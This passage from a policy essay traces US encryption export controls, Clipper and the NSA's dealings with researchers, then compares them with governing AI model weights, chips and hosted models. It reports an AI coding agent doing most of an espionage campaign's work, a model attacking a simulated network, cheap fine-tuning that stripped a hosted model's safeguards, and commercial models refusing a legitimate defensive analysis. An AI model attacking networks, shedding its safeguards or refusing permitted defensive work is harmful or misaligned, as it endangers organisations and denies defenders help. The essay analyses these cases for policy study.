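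Companies mattered because the government needed them to build the products. In May 1993, 26 large computer companies criticised the economics of Clipper through their trade association. A separate coalition of privacy advocates and companies, including Apple, IBM and Microsoft, wrote to President Clinton that month. AT&T belonged to both groups, even though it had agreed to put the chip in its phones.

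The alliance also won a concession in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, a law the FBI badly wanted. The act required telephone companies to make their new digital networks easy to wiretap. Under pressure from privacy advocates, Congress exempted companies from decrypting customers' messages unless they had supplied the encryption and held the key.

At least one observer noticed early that the companies and the activists wanted different things. Keyed In's *Historian detective work* (2022) quotes a February 1994 *Village Voice* article in which Julian Dibbell predicted that as customers' personal data became more valuable, business would become "an increasingly unreliable friend" to technology that hid it. Companies had good commercial reasons to oppose Clipper and export controls, but these were not reasons to hide customers' data from the companies themselves.

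### Researchers who sympathised with the NSA

Some researchers, such as Dorothy Denning, thought the government was partly right. Even Hellman applied for an NSA grant a few years after the agency tried to silence him.

Hellman's relations with the NSA began to improve in 1978, when Bobby Inman asked to visit him. Inman said every other senior person at the agency had advised against the visit, and that it was nice to see Hellman did not have horns. The two eventually became friends. When Inman sought a law to control cryptographic research, Hellman warned him it would backfire. Angry academics might hold back a paper, he said, but they would give 100 talks about it first. He thought the agency needed researchers to want to help.

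In the 1990s Hellman joined the National Academies' committee on encryption policy. Before starting, he imagined that he alone could decide whether to lift all export controls on encryption, and he worried about terrorists and criminals much more than before. In Corrigan-Gibbs's *Interview with Martin Hellman* (2014), he explained that he had been free to argue for openness alone while the NSA and the FBI were arguing for security. He still favoured looser controls, but he had noticed that he had been relying on his opponents to consider the security risks.

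Many academics also had financial ties to the government. Rogaway checked by hand the Crypto conference papers that acknowledged outside American funding. Fewer than 15 percent of those from 2000 to 2010 credited the Defense Department, compared with 65 percent of those from 2012 to 2015. The NSA advises other defence agencies on cryptography grants, so it may have influenced what they funded. It has sometimes advised the National Science Foundation too, and in 1996 it tried to stop the foundation from giving Rogaway a grant. The programme manager refused, and Rogaway knows of the attempt only because the manager was annoyed enough to tell him.

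### Hellman's doubts about his own motives

Two NSA employees flew to California in January 1976 to ask Diffie and Hellman to stop criticising the 56-bit key of the proposed Data Encryption Standard. Hellman recalled that they told him he was wrong about the key and that he would gravely harm national security if he kept talking, which he took to mean that he was right.

That evening he tried to work out what he ought to do. One reason to speak out was that the United States had more computers than any other country, and so had the most to lose from weak encryption. But he also thought, "Forget about what is right and wrong. You have a tiger by the tail". He would never have as much influence again. He believed at the time that he had dismissed this thought and decided on the merits.

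Hellman changed his mind in 1981 after watching *The Day After Trinity*, a documentary about the scientists who built the atomic bomb. They said they had joined the project to beat Nazi Germany to the weapon, but could not explain why they kept working after Germany's defeat. He concluded that they had decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it, and that he had done the same.

Martin Hellman still thinks that going public was right, but he calls this "sheer luck". He thinks he exaggerated every argument on his own side and tried to discredit the NSA's arguments even when they were valid. He would now present both sides' arguments and let people decide. His motives suggest that a researcher's confidence in a decision to publish is poor evidence that the decision is sound, though they do not make his arguments wrong. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, similarly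 told Corrigan-Gibbs that someone with a breakthrough wants people to know about it, and so is "an interested party".

Corrigan-Gibbs asked Hellman whether the NSA or the president could have said anything to stop him from publishing. Hellman said no, because he was "too ego-involved at the time". His answer is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade researchers with better reasons. But the NSA had not really tried to give him better reasons. By Hellman's account, it told him he was wrong when he was right. An honest request might have had more effect, at least on someone less personally invested.

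About ten years after the documentary, Stanford was in a patent dispute with RSA Data Security, and another company offered to pay for the fight in exchange for an exclusive licence. Hellman thought Stanford should accept, but he was so angry with RSA that he did not trust his own judgement. At his wife's suggestion, he left the decision to the university's licensing director. The director, who had the same financial interest but no grudge, also wanted to accept.

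### Rogaway's criticism

Hellman was asking whether he had been careful enough about harm, while Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, accused the whole field of doing too little good. Rogaway made the case in an invited lecture to the IACR in New Zealand in December 2015, two years after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents on the agency's mass surveillance. Most cryptographers seemed to think the leaks had nothing to do with them. Rogaway thought a field whose basic aim was secure communication had failed if ordinary people had almost no privacy online.

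He argued that scientists must try to benefit society as well as avoid harming it, because their work changes society and few outsiders understand it well enough to guide it. In his view, cryptographers could not excuse themselves by saying that they only did mathematics, since a cipher's design helps to determine who has power over whom. One of his examples is identity-based encryption, which lets a sender encrypt a message using only the recipient's email address. This is convenient, but it has key escrow built in, because a central authority issues everyone's secret key and can therefore read everyone's messages. Papers on the design usually call this authority a "Private Key Generator", which makes it sound like a piece of software.

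Rogaway believed that the field had once cared more about such things. His main evidence is a comparison of two papers from the early 1980s. In 1981 Chaum described a way to hide who is writing to whom:

1. The sender wraps a message in several layers of encryption, one for each relay computer on its route.
2. Each relay removes one layer, which tells it where to send the message next.
3. It waits until it has a batch of messages, then sends them on in a different order, so that an eavesdropper cannot match senders with recipients.

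The other paper, by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in 1982, gave a precise definition of secure encryption and a way to prove that a cipher met it. By 2015 each paper had around 4,000 citations. Rogaway compared the ten most-cited papers that cited Chaum with the ten most-cited papers that cited Goldwasser and Micali, and found that the two groups had no conference or journal in common. Cryptographers had built on Goldwasser and Micali's paper and left Chaum's problem largely to others. Rogaway rejected the explanation that Chaum's work was too informal, because the field had welcomed other problems before anyone had defined them exactly.

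The split looks real, but twenty papers are a small sample. Networking researchers also had an obvious interest in a system of relays, so the comparison can't show that cryptographers avoided the subject because it was political. Rogaway also quotes an NSA employee's report on a 1992 IACR conference. The employee wrote that nobody had proposed a new cipher or found a new attack on an old one, and did not see "how things could have been better for our purposes".

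Rogaway reminded his audience that the IACR's bylaws include a commitment "to serve the public welfare". He was quoting a 2013 version, and reports of the association's founding don't mention such a commitment, so it is unclear how seriously the founders took it.

Rogaway's idea of responsibility was nearly the opposite of Inman's. In 1982 Inman wanted scientists to ask whether a paper might help a foreign power. Rogaway wanted cryptographers to ask whether their work would help people escape surveillance, and to consider refusing Defense Department money. He saw no need for them to stop breaking ciphers. He argued that academics do this to tell users what is unsafe, whereas the NSA does it to read people's messages.

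### Replies to Rogaway

A computer science blog post, *On Phillip Rogaway's The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2016), tended to agree with him but asked whether he was blaming the right people. It suggested that the failure might lie in computer security more generally, or that good cryptography might exist but nobody was using it. One reader replied that there was very little to use, because academics had concentrated on puzzles while telling funders and the press that they were solving urgent security problems.

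Differential privacy limits how much the answers from a database reveal about any one person. Rogaway had complained that it treats the database's owner as trustworthy and everyone else as a threat. Ilya Mironov, an expert on differential privacy, told him that an organisation could use it to restrict its own analysts, and that in some versions people keep their own data. Rogaway accepted this but expected that in practice the owners would nearly always hold the data centrally, because that is efficient and is what they want.

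The blogger alinush, who had found the essay reassuring as a graduate student, was less sure ten years later. Alinush argued that morality can be "nothing but a luxury", because most people work for someone else and have to leave moral decisions to their employers. Appeals to morality might also exhaust people. As a more practical remedy, the blogger pointed to cryptocurrency projects, which had given cryptographers an alternative to military funding. These projects had paid for much of the past decade's work on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing why it is true.

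Kamara, in *Contextualizing Cryptography*, puts more of the blame on what the field rewards. Some researchers want to solve hard problems, some to understand the world and some to change it, but computer science mostly recognises the first group. The others learn to hide their motives or leave. Kamara does not want every paper to include a statement on its social impact. Kamara's 2020 talk, *Crypto for the People*, eventually led three doctoral students to set up a workshop for research that takes its social setting seriously.

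### Responsibility for harmful results

The field has no body that makes researchers accept either Inman's duty or Rogaway's. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) notes that European universities may discuss the civilian and military uses of research but often do not formally review the ethics of research ideas, so the decision falls to the researcher. *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023) does at least ask students to summarise the arguments in Rogaway's essay.

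Hellman strongly defended publication but saw limits to it. Corrigan-Gibbs asked him what he would do if he discovered a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA everywhere. Hellman said that just publishing it would be unethical because it would expose everybody's information. Responsible researchers often warn the people who run a vulnerable system, give them time to change it and then publish. But so many people relied on RSA that Hellman was not sure this would work, and he said he had no good answer.

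## Why the controls were lifted and whether the state lost

On September 16, 1999, the government announced changes that gave opponents of the export rules nearly everything they wanted, which surprised many of them. In July, Attorney General Janet Reno had been warning Congress of a "rising threat". The day after the announcement, McCullagh (1999) asked in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* why she and the country's generals had backed down. A good answer has to explain why the rules kept loosening during the 1990s and why the government conceded so much that September.

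### Copying

Software is hard to stop at a border. The National Academies noted that a disk holding an encryption program looks like any other disk, that perfect copies are cheap to make, and that one copy taken abroad is enough to make any number of others. Someone who knows how a cipher works can also take that knowledge abroad. The Academies' committee concluded that export controls could slow the spread of products but "cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge".

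The timing counts against copying as the immediate cause. PGP was abroad by 1991, and the government kept its rules for another eight years. It then relaxed them for banks first and for individuals and free software last. Officials who had given up on stopping copies would probably have started with free programs that anyone could download, since those were the hardest to control. Even in 2001, after the change, the Bureau of Export Administration maintained that encryption controls "can be very effective", because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's market.

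### Foreign products

Since 1969, Congress had recommended that licensing officials consider whether foreigners could get a controlled product elsewhere. President Clinton's 1996 order exempted encryption, but the argument that foreigners could get it elsewhere still carried political weight. The company Trusted Information Systems began counting foreign encryption products in April 1993 and took its results to Congress that October. Two of its researchers later worked on an update of the count at George Washington University.

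| Date of count | Foreign products | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | 450 | Not given |
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 |
| May 1999 | 805 | 35 |

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), the last count, found that at least 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group campaigning against the export rules, paid for part of the work.

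A count of products does not show how many people used them or how well they worked. By 1996 the survey team had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products on its list. The Academies' committee read some of the manuals and found serious flaws. One British program only advised against keys shorter than six characters and treated capital and small letters as the same. A six-character key therefore had 36⁶ possible values, about 2.2 billion, or roughly 1/500 as many as a 40-bit key. American products were not necessarily better. A reviewer unskilled in cryptography got into files protected by four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

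By 1999 Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American encryption products comparable on average. Their best evidence of commercial harm was a German company, Brokat, which sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported American browsers. Brokat had barely existed four years earlier, but by 1998 it had half the European internet banking market. Encryption made up no more than a tenth of its revenue, so American companies risked losing much more than encryption sales.

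The 1999 count cannot show whether the controls reduced availability abroad, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without them. Some foreign companies may even have entered the market because of the controls. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, nevertheless read the count as showing that the controls did nothing to reduce availability. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* makes the weaker claim that the count "arguably" led to changes in the rules. Hoffman and colleagues did give the count to Congress three months before the announcement, but Congress had already been hearing the same argument for nearly six years.

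Foreign governments also mattered, because American controls worked best if other countries had similar ones. According to Kehl and colleagues, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to endorse key escrow in early 1997, and the European Commission rejected the American proposals later that year. The United States got some help in December 1998, when the Wassenaar countries agreed to control stronger mass-market encryption software. The White House still gave way nine months later, which suggests that a lack of foreign support was not the decisive reason.

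### Companies and Congress

American companies complained mainly about lost sales. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute estimated the losses at $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. Online commerce made the complaint more pressing, since customers would not send card numbers over connections they thought were unsafe. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* reports that many businesses agreed key recovery was useful when someone lost a key, but wanted the market to develop it.

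In March 1996 Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have removed most export limits and prevented mandatory key escrow. The administration made concessions as such bills progressed. Vice President Gore announced the first concession seven months later and suggested that it met "many of the objectives of pending Congressional legislation". The 1998 concessions followed several months of talks with industry, police and privacy groups. By the time the White House gave way in 1999, the bill had 258 sponsors in the House.

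That was a clear majority of the 435 members, but overriding a presidential veto would have taken 290 votes if every member voted. Clinton could therefore probably have blocked the bill, though with some political damage. Route Fifty (1999) wrote that Clinton and Gore were good at "getting out in front of a parade that's already formed". CCIA, a computer industry association, said the bill "really provided the impetus" for the new policy, but it had lobbied for the bill and so had an interest in giving it credit.

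Commercial pressure would also explain the order in which customers gained access to strong encryption. Those who got it early, such as banks and online merchants, were the customers American software companies most wanted to serve.

### The courts and the election

The Ninth Circuit panel had ruled for Daniel Bernstein in May 1999, four months before the announcement. The ruling concerned only source code and the government was still contesting it, but the White House also lifted the controls on finished commercial products. Fear of losing in court would explain very well why the new rules exempted open source code from the licence that the panel had objected to, but not why they let Microsoft sell strong encryption abroad.

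The 2000 election might explain the timing. Gore was running for president, and CIOL, a technology news site, reported that pressure from industry was starting to hurt the Democrats' chances of keeping the White House and winning back Congress. This was a journalist's interpretation, not testimony from anyone who made the decision. Gore's 1996 concession also came five weeks before a presidential election, but American elections are frequent enough that this could be a coincidence.

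According to the White House (1999) transcript of the announcement, deputy national security adviser James Steinberg said that officials had been working on the issue together for several years, and thanked the deputy director of the NSA for an important contribution. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said the military supported the change because the Pentagon was the largest single user of cyberspace and needed strong encryption itself, but the Pentagon had already been in that position in July.

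The best-supported explanation for lifting the controls is pressure from companies, applied through Congress. Copying and foreign competition made the companies' case more convincing, because a rule that costs American companies sales is hard to defend if foreigners can get the product anyway. The influence of the courts and the election is largely untested. Testing it would require knowing what lawyers and political advisers told Clinton that summer.

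### The National Research Council study

The government had often said that outsiders would accept its policy if they could see the secret evidence. In November 1993 Congress set up something close to a test of this claim when it ordered a study of encryption policy by the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies. The Defense and Commerce Departments paid for the study.

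Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, chaired the 16-member committee. Its members included Ann Caracristi, who had retired from the NSA, and Martin Hellman. Others came from Citicorp, Bell Laboratories, the software industry, universities and law firms. Thirteen members received full security clearances and classified briefings, unlike the members of the 1980 study group on voluntary review.

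The cleared members agreed that the debate over national policy could take place "in a reasonable manner on an unclassified basis". Secret details mattered for particular decisions, such as how to treat exports to one country, but they did not change the general arguments. The National Academies published the 1996 report without a classified annex.

The committee acknowledged that the agencies might have held something back. But it noted that they had every reason to make their best case, and that members with long experience of classified work had heard nothing that contradicted it. Outsiders still had to trust someone, but they could now trust a mixed group that included one of the NSA's best-known critics.

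Bobby Inman argued in 1982 that the reasons for keeping information secret were often more sensitive than the information itself, and the committee accepted that this could be true. After a bombing in West Berlin, press reports revealed that the Americans had deciphered Libyan messages. Libya then changed its codes and bought better equipment from a Swiss firm. The NSA feared this kind of damage, although in this case it came from a disclosure about codebreaking successes and not from academic research.

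The committee recommended that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". Gore called the 1996 changes broadly consistent with its advice, so the study probably helped bring them about, or at least justify them. The rules of 2000 went considerably further.

### Covert weakening of standards

In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described a secret NSA effort to weaken commercial encryption. The best-known case is Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers that the standards agency NIST had published in 2006. Encryption programs need unpredictable numbers to make keys. Dual EC used a kind of geometry, but powers and remainders show how someone could rig it:

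1. The designer publishes the prime 23 and two constants, 5 and 10, without revealing that 10 is the remainder of 5³.
2. A device starts with a secret internal number, say 15. It raises 5 to the 15th power, divides by 23 and outputs the remainder, 19.
3. It then raises 10 to the 15th power and keeps the remainder, 5, as its next internal number.
4. The designer sees the output, 19, cubes it and divides by 23. The remainder is also 5.
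5. The designer now knows the device's internal number and can predict everything it will produce, including keys.

With numbers of realistic size, nobody else could work out the secret exponent, which is 3 in this example. Two Microsoft researchers showed publicly in 2007 that whoever chose Dual EC's constants, which had come from the NSA, could have kept such a secret number. No public document proves that the agency did so, but the leaks made this seem much more likely, and NIST told people to stop using the method.

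*AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (Whittaker, 2024) repeats an allegation that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to put a vulnerability in its software. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. If the allegation is true, the NSA obtained through a private contract the means to read encrypted communications that it had failed to obtain through the Clipper chip. Dual EC, the random number generator at issue, resembled the hidden trap door that people had wrongly suspected in the Data Encryption Standard.

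### Access through companies and devices

Encryption on a web connection protects a message only until it reaches the company's server. If the company can read the message there, the government can ask for it. The leaks showed that the NSA collected data from large internet companies in this way, and also broke into individual devices, where messages are readable before encryption and after decryption. Police have also obtained readable messages from companies. Whittaker gives the example of Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who helped her daughter obtain an abortion and went to prison after Meta gave police the two women's unencrypted messages.

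Jillian Foley, writing in Technology's Stories, treats the episode as a failure of regulation. The government tried a series of controls, and most collapsed under public opposition and new technology without any agreement on what should replace them. The computer scientist Peter Denning told an interviewer, "we never found a good solution to it". The NSA switched from public lobbying to covert methods, and the FBI took over the public argument. Foley argues that officials began to dispute what was technically possible because legal controls had failed. When Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, suggested that a country able to put a man on the moon could build secure access for police, Matt Blaze replied that this was like expecting to put a man on the sun.

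Foley's account explains well why the argument returned after 2013, but it is less convincing as evidence that the government lost nothing. Covert methods can fail when someone discovers them, and breaking into one device takes much more work than listening to an unencrypted line.

### Whittaker's claim and Bernstein's reply

Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, accepts that the 1999 change was an important win but argues that its legacy was "to trade privacy for encryption". In 1997 the Clinton administration endorsed advertising as a way to pay for online services and put no limits on companies' surveillance of their users. Companies quickly encrypted payments, but large email providers did not make PGP-style encryption a standard feature. They kept access to their customers' data, which the government could then quietly obtain.

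Much of this is hard to dispute, since the new export rules let companies use strong encryption but did not require them to protect anyone's privacy. Whittaker also suggests that officials may have given up control over encryption because they expected to get the data from companies anyway, but admits to having "no hard proof". Whittaker adds that the NSA began Bullrun, a programme against encryption, in 2000. The NSA might have started such a programme even after making a favourable bargain, but it might also have done so because it had lost and wanted its access back.

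In an October 2024 blog post, *The sins of the 90s*, Daniel Bernstein called Whittaker's claim about mass surveillance puzzling. There is good reason to doubt the claim, since the advertising policy came two years before the export change and did not depend on it. Online merchants in the United States and many other countries already had access to strong encryption by 1998, so internet commerce could have grown a great deal under the old rules. Companies also do not need strong encryption to collect data about their customers. The campaign against export controls did not address corporate surveillance, but there is little evidence that the campaign caused it.

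### Whether intelligence suffered

The National Academies had forecast that the United States would probably become less able to conduct traditional signals intelligence as encryption spread. There is some evidence that this happened. According to a 2010 GCHQ staff briefing that Snowden leaked, the agencies could by then exploit vast amounts of encrypted internet data that they had previously discarded, presumably because they could not read it. The briefing is also evidence that they recovered some of their access within about ten years.

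After the leaks, companies encrypted more of their traffic, and Apple and Google encrypted phones by default. The FBI complained that it was "going dark", meaning it could no longer read suspects' communications even with a warrant. Whittaker argues that companies collect far more data than the government could have gathered before. Both claims can be true, because a list of someone's contacts and movements is very useful but does not always reveal what they said.

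The total harm to intelligence gathering is unknown. Encryption would have spread to some extent even under the old rules, so the harm from relaxing them is only the access that agencies lost beyond what they would have lost anyway. Estimating that would require figures on how much foreign traffic the NSA could read in, say, 1999 and 2009. The agency is unlikely to publish them, for the same reason that David Boak would not say in 1981 whether the NSA could break the Data Encryption Standard.

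## Where AI resembles cryptography and where it does not

In 1982 Wallerstein doubted that other sciences could copy the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers, because cryptography had four advantages that they lacked. AI as a whole lacks them too:

| | Cryptography in 1982 | AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | A few dozen, mostly colleagues | Tens of thousands |
| Papers | Fewer than 100 a year | Thousands a year at each of the largest conferences |
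| Agency able to judge the work | The NSA, which used cryptography itself | Different agencies for different risks |
| Papers that caused problems | 2 of about 46 | Unknown |

An agency that reviewed a single AI conference with 5,000 papers would handle more than 100 times as many manuscripts as the NSA did in roughly the first year of voluntary review. If it objected at the NSA's rate, it would have to negotiate over about 217 of them. Papers are also only part of the field's output. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that users were increasingly modifying models as well as running them.

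An agency that understands software flaws may know little about voice fraud or biology, so no single reviewer could cover the field. Governments do have some competence in cybersecurity. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their results a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before it released the weights, but neither agency had power over the release.

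Wallerstein's conditions hold in some areas of AI research. The code-breaking research that the NSA raised with AI companies in 2026 involves very few organisations, and the agency is well qualified to judge it. The review system of the 1980s is therefore a better guide to that research than to AI publishing in general.

### What a control would cover

Encryption policy dealt with papers, software and chips. AI has a similar range of things to control, but they differ much more in what a recipient needs to use them:

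| | What a recipient needs | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's method | A computer and a programmer | No |
| A paper on training AI | Skill, data and often many chips | No |
| Model weights | Enough chips to run the model | No |
| A hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers | An account and an internet connection | Yes |

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication makes the most difference to people who can use a result but could not have discovered it. In AI, a new idea helps skilled researchers who had not thought of it, code helps people who could not write it from the paper, and weights help people who could not afford the training. Diffie and Hellman's paper disclosed almost everything needed to build their system, since any competent programmer could implement it cheaply.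 An AI developer can publish an idea without releasing the weights, which makes partial withholding more practical than it was in cryptography.

Published weights are as hard to recall as PGP was, and users can remove their safeguards. The safeguards of hosted models can be compromised too. In an experiment that Gomes cites, researchers did this to an older OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents, through the company's own service for customising models. But OpenAI could change or close that service, whereas a developer cannot stop people from modifying weights they have already downloaded.

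In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off a hosted model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that a Commerce Department letter of June 12 required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Customers who used them through other companies' cloud services lost access at the same time. International access to the more widely used model returned on July 1. Phil Zimmermann could not have withdrawn PGP this way, even under a court order, because users ran their own copies.

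### Chips

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer finds that only encryption has no physical assets a government could control, because it runs on any computer.

Training a leading AI model does require such assets. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs a power supply of roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. They report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced models. A data centre is also much easier to find than a copy of PGP, although people do smuggle the chips. According to Gomes, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and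 May 2025.

Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one, but the amount varies widely. Smaller models run on ordinary home computers. Kimi K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*), so many people who can download the model cannot use it.

Controls based on computing power also become outdated, much as limits on key length did. A US rule issued in January 2025 placed the weights of closed models under export control if their training had used more than 10²⁶ operations, though the government rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. On that estimate, two years after the rule was issued, a developer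 could match a model at the limit with an eighth of the computation, and the new model would fall outside the rule. The 40-bit limit became outdated because attackers' computers improved, but a training limit would become outdated even under perfect control of chips, because developers' methods improve.

### Attack and defence

A strong cipher mainly protects its user, though it can also hide evidence of a crime. A capable AI model can break into a company's network, which a cipher cannot do. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's coding agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the campaign, which targeted about thirty organisations, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. In the British and American test of July 2026, Kimi K3 got all the way through a weakly defended simulated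 company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models of the time succeeded six or seven times in ten.

The same skill helps defenders. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Until then only attackers had known about the flaw, and programmers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to judge whether publishing such knowledge helps attackers or defenders more:

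1. Would attackers have found or obtained it anyway?
2. Do they have the skill and resources to use it?
3. Would defenders have known about the danger without the publication?
4. Does an effective defence exist, and will more people work on one as a result?
5. How cheaply and quickly can the defence reach everyone who needs it?

Software flaws usually do well on the last two questions, because a company can write a patch in weeks and send it out over the internet. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in Clipper, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. AI-generated speech may be even harder to defend against. Criminals have imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, and people cannot easily stop treating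 a familiar voice as proof of identity. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication gives less protection in AI than in computer security, and that it would do more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases.

Cryptography falls between software flaws and locks in how easily a published weakness can be fixed. A better cipher can completely defeat a newly published attack but may take years to spread, as the export-grade settings that lasted until 2015 showed. Since 2020, AI has become much better at finding software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism is less convincing in that area because software can be patched, though Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

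Restrictions can also hinder defenders, as the export rules did when they left most American users of Netscape with the version with weak encryption. In July 2026 Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. It asked commercial models to analyse the attacker's commands, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like part of an attack. According to Commey, Hugging Face completed the analysis using GLM 5.2, an open-weight model on its own computers, and covered more than 17,000 recorded events. This is one incident, and nobody has published figures on how often such refusals happen.

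### The worst case

The damage that officials feared from public cryptography was serious but gradual. Vermeer judges that the security risks of spreading encryption were probably smaller than those discussed for AI, which some people warn could cause a global catastrophe. But Vermeer wrote in 2024 that the catastrophic scenarios for AI lacked the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war.

If AI could cause greater losses than encryption, that is a reason for stronger controls, but it also makes partly effective controls less valuable. A few copies of an encryption program abroad did little harm, so a rule that kept encryption from most people achieved much of its purpose. If one group with one copy of a model could cause a catastrophe, a rule that stopped 99 groups out of 100 might still fail. The encryption controls were weakest against this kind of user, someone determined to get the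 software.

### Companies that profit from closed models

Pressure from companies that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad is the best-supported explanation for the end of the export controls. AI companies have no such common interest. In July 2026, after reports that the government might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others published a statement in favour of open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the leading developers of closed models did not sign the statement as first published, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

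A company that sells access to a closed model keeps its subscription income, its users' data and its control over the product. Commey points out that it gets these benefits whether or not secrecy makes anyone safer, so it may want more restriction than is good for society. Conversely, a company may release weights to undercut a competitor or to make its own model the standard, while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Nvidia also profits from open models, because it sells chips to people who run them.

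Companies' positions are therefore poor evidence about security, but they help predict how long a rule will last. Limits on open weights would have some powerful commercial supporters, which the encryption controls never had. Limits on selling hosted models abroad would hurt the leading developers directly and would probably meet the kind of opposition officials faced in the 1990s.

### How writers use the precedent

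By 2018 some AI researchers were citing encryption export rules as an example to avoid, or at least to follow very cautiously. They reasoned that AI, like cryptography, consists of algorithms, runs on general-purpose computers and has many legitimate uses. That description fits AI less well now that the leading models depend on huge clusters of specialised chips.

Vermeer calls encryption a "cautionary tale" and warns against rules that depend heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. But Vermeer also concludes that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although motivated users still got it. According to Vermeer, the controls worked at first because officials had persuaded academics and companies that they were needed, and failed once that consensus broke down. The early consensus seems to have been weak, however, because the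 1980 study group never saw the evidence for restraint and the professional societies stayed divided over voluntary review.

Two papers from 2026 cite the encryption controls to argue against controls on open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the encryption controls failed as knowledge spread through publications and open-source software and as industry pressure grew. They write that open-weight models raise the same problem in a new form. Gomes attributes the failure to how easily code can be copied, and concludes that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges".

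Gomes proposes putting controls into AI chips. Tamper-resistant hardware would keep a signed record of large training runs, and a chip would lose some of its capabilities if it failed to report on schedule. Clipper was also a tamper-resistant chip with a government function, but its customers could turn to cheap software instead. Buyers of advanced AI chips have far fewer alternatives, because Nvidia designs and TSMC makes essentially all of them. Foreign customers might still react as they did to Clipper. Gomes cites a warning that a remote off switch could deter even allied countries from using such chips.

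### Whether controls on open weights would fail

Copying did not immediately make encryption controls ineffective. The main controls stayed in force for years after PGP had gone abroad, and they still delayed encryption for people who would not go looking for PGP. Whether similar controls on AI model weights would fail depends on whom a government is trying to delay.

Commey built a mathematical model of this question. It separates sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, from defenders, such as the people who maintain software, and from opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. When a developer withholds a model, adversaries and defenders look for a substitute. They might build one, steal one or download a foreign one. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Commey's main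 example uses a rate of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders:

| Group | Average wait | Still without a substitute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunists, if they never find one | – | 100% | 100% |

Going by these percentages, if the model is equally useful to everyone, a public release would after a year have made more difference to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries, and the most difference to opportunists. The order of defenders and sophisticated adversaries depends entirely on the rates, which Commey chose for illustration. With a rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, 82 percent of adversaries and 22 percent of defenders would still be waiting after a year, so withholding would mostly delay the adversaries.

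A developer can also give selected defenders early access, but this gives them a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose the defenders have a year before the release. If they need about five months on average and adversaries need about a year, the defenders have a 70 percent chance of finishing in time. If the defenders need two years and adversaries need three months, the chance is 11 percent.

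Commey used 2,048 combinations of assumptions to compare four policies: permanent control, early access for defenders followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Each policy was best under some combinations. Permanent control was best in 18 percent of all combinations, but this figure ranged from 8 to 32 percent when Commey narrowed or widened the assumptions. The percentages don't measure how likely each policy is to be right, but they show that ease of copying is not enough to identify the best policy without evidence about who has substitutes and how much harm opportunists would do.

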